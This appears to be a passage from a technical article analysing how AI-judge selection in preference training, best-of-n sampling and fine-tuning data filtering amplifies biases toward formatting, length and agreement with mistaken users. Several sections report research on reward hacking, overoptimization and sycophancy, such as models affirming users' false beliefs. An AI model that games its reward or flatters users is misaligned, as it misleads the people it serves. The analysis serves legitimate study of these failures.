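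$$\bar g_{\beta} - \bar g_{\text{base}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(g,\,e^{r/\beta})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

Shapira and colleagues prove this, but in their paper a larger β means a larger change. Here β is the strength of the penalty, as in the DPO loss, so it has the opposite effect.

DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards, so the 65% preference in the example means a reward difference of $\log(0.65/0.35) = 0.619$. Under the formula, the optimum multiplies the odds of a formatted answer by $e^{0.619/\beta}$, which is about 488 when $\beta = 0.1$. The odds rise from 0.43 (30% against 70%) to about 209, so 99.5% of answers are formatted.

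The answers may also differ in quality, and the reward may reflect that. If quality is unrelated to formatting, its effect on the reward scales both groups by the same factor, which cancels.

| β | Judge picks formatted in 53% of equal pairs | Judge picks formatted in 65% of equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| 0.5 | 35.3% | 59.6% |
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 99.5% |

The table gives the share of formatted answers at the exact optimum, starting from 30%. The 53% column uses a figure from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a theoretical paper on whether stress among human raters could distort preference labels. The paper calculates that moving a preference from 50% to 53% changes the reward difference by only about 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, that change nearly doubles the share of formatted answers, while under best-of-2 the same preference would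 add 1.3 percentage points.

### Why real training stops short of the optimum

The 99.5% figure describes the optimum and is a poor forecast of what a training run will produce. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and exact optimization, and they note that real systems have limited data, model capacity and compute. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that the result depends on the optimization procedure and on how the reward varies across answers. Neither paper measures how far real training falls short of the optimum.

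The DPO loss may help explain why a run stops early. When 35% of the labels point the other way, even a perfect fit on mixed pairs lowers the loss only from 0.693 at the base policy to 0.647. Because the possible reduction is so small, other things in the data can easily have more influence on the model's weights, and a developer watching the loss would see almost no change.

But stopping training early offers only limited protection. Halfway to the optimum in log-odds, the multiplier is 22 instead of 488, and 90% of answers are already formatted. To keep that share below 50%, training would have to stop about a seventh of the way there.

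### Growth with n depends on the tails

The two-candidate formula uses only the probability that the judge prefers the formatted answer. With more candidates, the result depends on the whole distribution of the judge's scores, especially the upper tail, or how quickly very high scores become rare.

Suppose the judge's score is the quality it perceives plus a fixed bonus for formatting, and that perceived quality has the same distribution for formatted and plain answers. The table compares three such distributions. In each column, the bonus is set so that the formatted answer wins 65% of mixed pairs, so all three give the same result at $n = 2$.

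| Candidates | Formatted share, Gumbel quality | Formatted share, Gaussian quality | Formatted share, uniform quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 4 | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| 16 | 43% | 52% | 69% |
| 100 | 44% | 62% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 71% | over 99% |

In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, each additional point of score makes an answer about 2.7 times rarer. A bonus of 0.619 points therefore makes a formatted answer 1.86 times as likely as a plain one to reach any given high score. If 30% of candidates are formatted and 70% are plain, the formatted share of the top-scoring answers is $0.30 \times 1.86 / (0.30 \times 1.86 + 0.70)$, or 44.3%, and drawing more candidates does not raise it further.

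This is also the value for $\beta = 1$ in the earlier table, because best-of-n with Gumbel noise approximates penalized training. Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026) prove in *ExpBoN* that choosing the highest of $n$ rewards after adding Gumbel noise to each is the same as picking an answer at random with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that this random choice approaches the optimum of penalized training as $n$ grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Best-of-n with a very noisy judge thus behaves like training with a strong penalty. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) covers the other extreme, where the noise vanishes and the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

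The tail of a Gaussian, or normal, distribution thins ever faster, so the same bonus helps more at higher scores, and the formatted share tends to 100% as the number of candidates $n$ grows. Convergence is extremely slow because the highest of $n$ Gaussian scores grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. The share is 52% with 16 candidates and still about 86% with a million, so the limit has little practical relevance for a developer who samples 16 answers.

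If quality is uniformly distributed, it has a hard upper limit. A formatted answer near that limit gets a score that no plain answer can reach, so formatted answers quickly dominate the selection. On a real scale of 1 to 10, however, the bonus cannot lift a score above 10. Once several candidates have a 10, the choice among them is random, and the share of selected answers that are formatted levels off at the formatted share of the base policy's top-scoring answers.

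Heavier tails than the Gumbel's have the opposite effect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, selecting for very high scores selects for error alone, and average quality falls back to the base policy's. The same theorem applies with the roles exchanged. If perceived quality has the heavy tail, a few exceptional answers decide the outcome, the bonus becomes irrelevant, and the formatted share returns towards 30%.

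A heavy tail can therefore help or harm, depending on which part of the score it belongs to. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the harmful case, where the gap between a measure and its goal has a heavy tail. As selection gets stronger, the correlation between the measure and the goal fades only very slowly if the gap is Gaussian, but it can become negative if the gap follows a power law.

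The two methods of selection also behave differently in the harmful case. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward has a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, so the β penalty on them is very small. Best-of-n is easier to contain. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that its average reward can grow no faster than a power of $\log n$ for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions.

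Kwa and colleagues had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model. The scores looked roughly Gaussian, which suggests that the middle column of the table is closest to a real judge. But each text began with random tokens, so the distribution does not show how scores vary among answers to the same question, which is what best-of-n depends on. A prompted judge's scores may also have a very different distribution.

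### A small test can get the direction wrong

The upper tail of the scores can even reverse the drift. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which weak selection favours a feature and strong selection removes it. For example, suppose 30% of answers are formatted, and these all score 1. Of the plain answers, 90% score 0 and 10% are outstanding and score 3.

With two candidates, the formatted share rises from 30% to 46.8%, because most plain answers are poor. With 50 candidates, at least one is an outstanding plain answer 97% of the time, and the formatted share falls to 2.7%. In penalized training, the share likewise rises at first, to 34% at $\beta = 2$, then falls to 29% at $\beta = 1$ and 7% at $\beta = 0.5$.

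For very weak selection, the direction of the drift depends only on which group has the higher average reward. This difference in averages is convenient to measure, and Shapira and colleagues use it in their experiments. A developer who plans to sample 50 answers should measure the drift at 50.

### How far best-of-n can move the model

The multiplier $n\,U^{n-1}$ also gives a limit on the total change. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the selected answers, which is $\log n$ plus $n-1$ times the average of $\log U$. The winner's $\log U$ averages $-1/n$, so

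$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The limit is 0.19 for two candidates, 0.64 for four, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for a thousand. Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many earlier papers gave it as the exact value. The bound is close to the true divergence when the policy almost never writes the same answer twice, as with long answers. For a question such as the capital of France, many candidates are identical and the true divergence can be far smaller. In their simplest example, a policy with two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the expression grows indefinitely as candidates are added.

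The bound does not show which features change. Raising the share of formatted answers from 30% to 99.5% and changing nothing else would require a divergence of 1.17. Best-of-16 can diverge further than that from the base policy and still return formatted answers only 52% of the time, as in the Gaussian column, because most of its divergence comes from raising perceived quality.

The judge's own win rate doesn't show whether selection improved quality either. When the judge scores the $n$ candidates and one fresh answer from the base policy, each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to score highest. The selected answer therefore beats the fresh one with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 80% for $n = 4$. Ties can only lower this figure, as Beirami and colleagues show. This result doesn't depend on what the judge values, so a judge that looked only at formatting would give the same 80% win rate as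 a perfect judge of quality, if it had no ties.

### Features that come along, and features that never appear

The covariance doesn't depend on why a feature and a high score go together, so selection can increase a feature even if the judge gives it no credit.

Suppose a judge ignores formatting and always picks a long answer over a short one. Half the answers are long, and 40% of the long answers are formatted, compared with 20% of the short ones, so 30% of all answers are formatted. With four candidates, at least one is long 94% of the time, and the formatted share of the selected answers rises to 39%. A test that added Markdown to an answer without changing its length would correctly show no formatting bias in this judge, but it would not predict this increase in formatting.

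These nine points count as amplification only to the extent that the judge favours long answers more than the reference judgement does.

Selection also requires variation among the answers. For a yes-or-no feature, both covariance formulas contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the answers have the feature and zero when all or none do. If the base policy never uses emoji, best-of-n cannot return an answer with emoji, however strongly the judge prefers them. Penalized training cannot introduce them either, because it rescales the base policy's probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero.

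Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy is effectively safe from amplification if it is confident in its own knowledge and so almost never agrees with a false claim. This is true of best-of-n with few candidates. If 1% of answers have a feature, best-of-4 cannot raise the share above 3.9%. Under penalized training, however, such a policy may not be safe, because the multiplier of 488 from the earlier example would raise a feature from 1% to 83% of answers at the optimum.

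The argument also assumes that the base policy writes all the candidates. When developers add answers from other models, as the Olmo 3 team did for its preference pairs, the judge can favour features that the base policy never produces.

### Experiments with mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on agreement with false beliefs. Their "bias injection" adds a bias to the prompt, not to the judge. In a typical prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. In another version, the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" The judges were three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences.

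For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to correct mistakes, then compared the average rewards. The supportive answers had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining prompts, the corrective answers had the higher average, so selection should make the model less sycophantic on those prompts.

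To test that prediction, the researchers next split the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that didn't. They then ran best-of-n on fresh answers from a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3. As $n$ grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less common on the others.

This result supports the formula's prediction about the direction of the drift, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The experiment also provides evidence that a reward gap measured on answers one model wrote to specification carries over to another model's ordinary answers. It doesn't compare the size of the drift with the size the covariance formula predicts.

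The cause of the gap is also uncertain. An answer written to support the user may be warmer, more assertive or shorter than a correction, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. The reward models may have favoured a style that accompanies agreement rather than agreement itself. Best-of-n would increase agreement either way, but a developer would need to know which preference was responsible to correct the reward model.

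The evidence for training is weaker. The researchers compared the fine-tuned Llama 3 with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which agreed with mistaken users more often. The theory predicts an increase, but one pair of models is not enough to determine how much of it came from the reward.

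## Choosing the best of n answers at inference time

Best-of-n returns the answer the judge prefers among n answers at inference time, when a trained model answers users' questions. Developers control how much the answers differ by setting the temperature, which determines how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, the answers would be nearly identical.

The system also needs a rule for choosing among answers that tie for the top score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, returned the one generated first. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, picked one at random. If all the answers come from one model and one prompt, the two rules have the same effect, because the order of the answers is unrelated to their content. Returning the longest tied answer would make the returned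 answers longer on average, even with an unbiased judge.

Every extra candidate adds to the cost, so a developer needs to know how much better the selected answer is.

### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

Landesberg measures this with the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

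Quality here is the average score under a reference judgement. A judge recovers 0% of the possible gain in quality over a random choice if it does no better than chance, and 100% if it always finds the best answer. Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge returns the first. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the average quality is 0.74.

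By this measure, Llama 3 8B recovered 27% of the possible gain in the earlier example, where it chose among three of its own answers to grade-school maths problems.

Landesberg's main test uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt has four comparable answers, three from Llama 3.3 70B (one with a different system prompt) and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference is a quality score that came with the released data. Landesberg took this score as given and describes it as a proxy for true quality.

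Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, but its picks recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Landesberg writes that teams often treat a correlation of about 0.5 as good enough to start selecting with a judge.

### Why overall agreement misleads

The overall correlation reflects both a judge's ability to tell which prompts have generally better answers and its ability to tell which answer to a given prompt is best. Only the second ability helps with best-of-n, because the system always chooses between answers to the same prompt.

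In Landesberg's data, most of the variation is between prompts. Differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation falls to 0.27. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$$

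With $r_{\text{within}} = 0.27$, the second term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts, so a judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random could still reach an overall correlation of 0.41.

Easy comparisons also inflate the figures. The dataset includes a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. When Landesberg added it to the comparison, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart. A developer whose model rarely writes terrible answers would learn little from such a test.

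Landesberg also ran five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, as expected if judge scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution within each prompt. The judge's pick would then lie $r_{\text{within}}$ times as far above the average answer as the best answer does, whatever the number of candidates. The rule also fits a set of 512 maths problems, where the reference is whether the answer is correct. The within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

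It fits less well elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four candidates and GPT-4.1 mini chose among them. The correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. This pilot is the closest to ordinary best-of-n, in which one model writes all the candidates, but 24 prompts are too few for a reliable figure.

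### Ties, and comparing answers instead of scoring them

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt got the same score 66.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. At least two answers nearly always shared the top score, so the final choice was often random.

Ties limit both quality gains and drift from the base policy. If all four answers get the same score, the system returns one at random, so the average length stays the same as the base policy's. But a coarse scale doesn't remove the judge's bias. If the judge scores an answer one step higher for having headings, that step decides the outcome whenever the answers would otherwise tie.

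One remedy is to ask the judge which of two answers is better. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, again with GPT-5. Separate scores left 59.8% of the pairs tied and recovered 21.1% of the possible gain, while direct comparison left 3.9% tied and recovered 61.2%. The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference favoured one answer. Direct comparison nearly always picked a winner in these pairs, and 78.5% of its picks were right, so GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores did not reflect. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raise the recovery figures somewhat.

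The advantage of comparisons did not carry over to a stricter test with four candidates. For each of 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini scored the four answers in separate calls, then compared all six possible pairs. Recovery was 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons, and the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, recovery was 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons. The 79.8% is almost four times GPT-5's result in the main test, so a judge's recovery rate can differ greatly from one test to another.

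Comparing answers could also increase the effect of a judge's biases. The judge has to pick a winner even when the answers are nearly equal in quality, which is when a preference for length or Markdown is most likely to decide the choice. Landesberg cites earlier research in which comparisons did amplify judges' biases.

In a related experiment, Landesberg adjusted the five judges' scores with a statistical model that took answer length into account. This let length break ties, though it was often a poor basis for choosing between answers. On average, recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points, but the share of untied pairs that the judges ordered correctly fell by 3.7 points.

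Averaging repeated scores is a more neutral way to break ties. When GPT-5 scored each answer five times, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. But the accuracy of its choices rose by only three percentage points, which suggests that many of the broken ties were between answers it could not distinguish.

### Larger gains with a marking scheme

Zhang and colleagues report a much more favourable result. They used 400 questions, half about medicine and half about science, each with its own rubric listing what a good answer should contain. Two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote up to 40 answers per question. The judges, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 30B, read the rubric and gave each answer one score from 0 to 100. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the selected answers.

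Selecting from several candidate answers beat using a single answer in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and number of candidates. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 with four candidates and 17.2 points with 40. The candidates' average quality barely changed as their number grew, so the gain came from selecting among them.

This is consistent with Landesberg's low recovery rates. A gain in points can be large and still be a small part of what perfect selection would achieve, particularly when a weak model's answers vary widely in quality. Zhang and colleagues' judges also had a marking scheme for each question, which a judge in an ordinary chat product would not have.

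The grader was also an AI model and followed the same rubric as the judges, so any preference it shared with them would count as quality. If the reference used to measure amplification had the same bias as the judge, the measured amplification would be zero. One judge came from the same model family as the grader, but answers selected by the Qwen judge also improved.

Zhang and colleagues told the judges not to reward an answer just for being longer, but the rubric may still favour length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that in another system trained on rubrics, criteria requiring an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of them. With such a rubric, a judge can follow its instructions exactly and still select longer answers. Whether that is a bias depends on whether users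 want everything the rubric requires.

*reWordBench* (2025) shows one way to check for a grader's length bias. The paper uses Llama 3 70B to compare best-of-n answers chosen by two reward models, one of which was trained to be more consistent. To rule out a preference for longer answers, the researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The more consistent reward model still won 58% and 57% of comparisons in two settings. Only 100 to 250 pairs remained in each setting, so the margin of error is wide, but the check needs no human labels.

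The judge can also select among unfinished answers. In beam search, the model writes several continuations of an unfinished answer, the judge keeps the most promising, and the process repeats. This made Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions worse. The average score fell from 55.1 without selection to 40.5 when gpt-oss-20b kept one of four continuations at each step, and to 51.0 when it kept five of 20. An early mistake by the judge removes every answer that would have followed from the discarded text, whereas best-of-n compares finished answers.

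### What else the selected answers have in common

The recovery rate reveals nothing about length or formatting. The covariance formula from the previous section covers any feature, and it becomes easy to use if judge scores and the feature are jointly normal among answers to the same prompt:

$$\text{drift} = \rho\, s\, m_n$$

Across answers to the same prompt, $\rho$ is the correlation between the feature and the judge's score, and $s$ is the feature's standard deviation. The factor $m_n$ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.16 for 40.

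Suppose that the lengths of answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 100 words ($s = 100$) and that length has a correlation of 0.3 with the judge's score. Best-of-4 then lengthens the average answer by 31 words, best-of-16 by 53, and best-of-40 by 65. Going from four candidates to 40 requires ten times as many answers and roughly doubles the added length. If length also has a correlation of 0.2 with the reference judgement, selection by the reference would add 21 words at $n = 4$, so only the remaining 10 words are amplification.

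Based on the same factor, the gain in quality should grow 2.1-fold between 4 and 40 candidates. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average gain grew 2.2-fold, so the normal approximation is reasonable for quality there, though it may not be for length.

A judge's scores can also correlate negatively with length, and then best-of-n shortens the answers. Soumik found preferences both for and against padded answers, so a developer can't know whether best-of-n will lengthen or shorten answers without testing the judge.

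A developer can measure the drift directly by sampling many answers to each prompt, ranking them by the judge's score, and averaging the feature at each rank across prompts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for length in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, with 50 answers per prompt. They ranked the answers with several versions of a reward model, each trained with a different penalty on how much the reward depended on length. The answers near the top of the ranking were shorter when the penalty was stronger.

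One such ranking contains the result for every smaller n. If the developer draws n answers at random from a pool of N, the answer at rank k is the best of them with probability

$$w_k = \binom{N-k}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

The average length under best-of-n is the sum of the average lengths at each rank, weighted by $w_k$. In a pool of 50, the top answer has a weight of 8% for $n = 4$, 32% for $n = 16$ and 100% for $n = 50$. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues used this kind of calculation for quality, and it works equally well for length, headings or expressions of confidence. The developer needs to run the judge only once on each answer.

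Measurements of this kind with prompted judges seem to be scarce. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar one, in which prompted judges ranked several models' answers to the same medical question. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, after adjustment for the model that wrote it and its position in the list. In simulated medical conversations, the figure rose from 1.66 places after two turns to 3.00 after six.

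These effects are large, but they don't show what best-of-n would do. The answers came from different models, so their lengths probably vary more than those of repeated answers from one model. The figures also don't show how much of the longer answers' advantage was deserved, since a more complete medical answer is often better.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

Sampling more answers raises the judge's expected score for the winner or leaves it unchanged. The winner's true quality, however, can rise at first and then fall, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. This can happen when the judge gives its highest scores to wrong but convincing answers, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

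Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then selected answers with a small model and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

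The gold score followed a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base policy, for which Gao and colleagues use the earlier expression $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gain in the gold score is then

$$R(d) = a\,d - b\,d^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of selection and the second is the damage from the reward model's errors, which grows faster. Quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and is back at the base policy's level at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

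The peak is very sensitive to $b$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, quality peaks at about 1,400 candidates. If $b$ is 0.4, it peaks at about 12. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so developers could choose from more candidates before quality fell. A larger base policy gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average

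$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of quality. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. Noise of this kind wastes part of the selection but never reverses it. For quality to fall, either the noise must have a heavier tail or the relation between score and quality must change among the highest-scoring answers.

Gao and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of the decline, and they use length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. Selection then favours answers longer than any in the data, where that rule fails. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

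Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 candidates to measure how much the best achievable quality improves with more training data. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak gain by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, growth with $\log M$ fits almost equally well, but the results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit of this form for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. The limit depends on either the divergence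 from the base policy or the logarithm of the amount of data, whichever is smaller. Beyond a certain point, extra candidates therefore can't help unless the reward model is trained on more comparisons.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true quality falls while the judge's score keeps rising. They prove that as n grows, average quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. If it falls throughout, the best choice is $n = 1$.

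The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose quality is 0 for the half of answers that the judge ranks lowest, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0 from the 90th to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Average quality then rises from 0.40 with one candidate to 0.61 with three, falls to 0.05 with 50, and climbs back to 0.63 with 1,000. The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises, which may be common in practice. Still, finding a single peak over a small range of n does not rule out another outside that range.

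Khalaf and colleagues tested the theory on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The judges were reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on labels from a larger reward model. In some runs with a quarter of the labels flipped, quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. In others, the small model disagreed with the larger one from the start, and any selection lowered quality. Regularized and pessimistic versions of best-of-n are designed to stop before quality starts to fall.

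These three studies all use trained reward models rather than prompted judges, and most of their experiments treat the scores of another, larger reward model (the gold model) as the true quality. Those experiments can detect errors the small model makes in imitating the gold model, but not a bias that both share. If the gold model overvalues length, longer answers get higher gold scores and look like an improvement. A prompted judge also hasn't learned from a known number of comparisons, so a developer can't use the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule to estimate how far they can safely select with it. Zhang and colleagues' results for prompted judges were still improving at 40 candidates, but only as measured by an AI grader with the same rubric.

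### Drift that ends with the selection

Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights. If a developer finds that the judge has made answers too long, turning off selection returns answers in new conversations to the base policy's usual length. Replacing the judge or reducing n takes effect just as quickly. In existing conversations, answers may stay long for a little while, because the model's earlier answers remain in its context and it may continue in the same style.

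The drift also doesn't build up across questions, because the answers to every prompt are sampled from the same base policy. If the judge's choices make answers 31 words longer on average today, they will make them about 31 words longer next month, provided the questions are similar.

If the developer saves the selected answers and trains on them, however, the model learns to write such answers without a judge, and the drift remains even after the judge is removed.

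## Choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning by judge score

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, so the choice of examples shapes the model's style as well as its accuracy. A developer can use an AI judge to filter an existing dataset or to pick the best of several new answers to each prompt.

### Filtering a dataset by a score threshold

An early example is *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which started with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model. ChatGPT scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 5, and the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA models on the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Developers still use this method. For *LegalOne* (2026), a family of legal models, a judge scores each example from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, and the developers discard any example with a score below 7.

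The filter applies the same threshold to answers to different prompts, so it also changes the mix of topics. Only 85 of Alpaca's 718 coding examples passed, while about 127 would have passed at the average rate. Chen and colleagues found that the resulting model was no better at coding than a model trained on all the data, although it was better at most other skills. Changing the mix of topics can also change the style. If coding answers contain more Markdown than other answers, dropping a larger share of them lowers the share of Markdown even when formatting has no effect on the judge's scores.

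The drift in the training data depends on how often answers with and without a feature pass. If a share $p$ of the dataset is formatted, and formatted and plain answers pass at rates $a$ and $b$, the formatted share of the kept examples is

$$p_{\text{kept}} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

A stricter threshold usually widens the gap between the two pass rates. In the earlier example, 30% of answers are formatted, perceived quality is Gaussian and the judge prefers the formatted answer in 65% of mixed pairs. Under these assumptions, keeping the top 39,000 of Alpaca's examples, as Chen and colleagues did in a test with a threshold of 4.0, would raise the formatted share to 34%. Keeping 9,229 would raise it to 48%, and keeping 1,000 to 61%.

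### Picking the best of several answers

Rejection sampling fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. It keeps every prompt in the dataset, so the judge can't change the mix of topics.

The PiKa dataset works the same way, except that GPT-4o writes the answers for other models to learn from. To check for length bias, Yin and colleagues examined 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The answers chosen by the reward model averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 4,969. The reward model chose the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length had no relation to the scores.

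Yin and colleagues conclude that length was not the dominant factor, and the figures support that. The drift toward longer answers is also smaller than 7.5%, because it should be measured against a random choice among all five answers. If the rejected answers are the other four, the chosen answer is about 6% longer than the average candidate. But the analysis has no reference judgement, so it can't show how much of the preference for longer answers was justified.

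### What the model learns from the kept examples

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of kept examples. The loss is lowest when the model gives each kind of answer the same probability as it has in $S$. If 36.3% of the kept answers are formatted, as in the earlier best-of-2 example, the trained model should format about 36.3% of its answers to similar prompts. The judge's scores have no further influence once the developer has chosen the examples.

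The feature rates in the kept data are therefore a useful first forecast of the model's answers, but the answers can differ considerably from it. PiKa's answers average 5,305 characters, yet a Llama 3 8B model trained on them wrote answers averaging only 1,927 characters on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. AlpacaEval's prompts are generally simpler than PiKa's, which ask for expert analysis. The model seems to have learned to match the length of its answer to the kind of prompt, which the loss rewards.

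Training can also change a behaviour that the developer didn't select for. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning five models on conversations with a warmer style made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. A developer who checked only the warmth of the kept examples would have missed this effect.

### Keeping the longest answers instead

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their filtered model with one trained on all of Alpaca and one trained on 9,229 random examples. GPT-4 preferred the filtered model to both. Three people also compared the larger, 13B version of the filtered model with a 13B model trained on all of Alpaca. Across 160 prompts, the filtered model won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

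Longer answers could explain some of these wins. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected examples by length alone, training models on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They compared these with models trained on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored highest, following the AlpaGasus method. On five sets of prompts, both GPT-4 and PaLM 2 preferred the answers of the Llama 2 7B model trained on the longest examples to those of the model trained on the highest-scoring ones.

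The table gives each model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with the average length of its answers in characters in brackets.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,002 examples | 2.74% (586) | 3.42% (450) | 3.90% (556) |
| 1,000 with the highest judge scores | 2.69% (745) | 4.91% (502) | 4.87% (540) |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16% (1,810) | 7.13% (937) | 4.80% (1,104) |

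With all three models, a rule that ignores content did about as well as the judge or better. So a developer who reports that judge-selected data beats the full dataset hasn't shown that the judge was needed.

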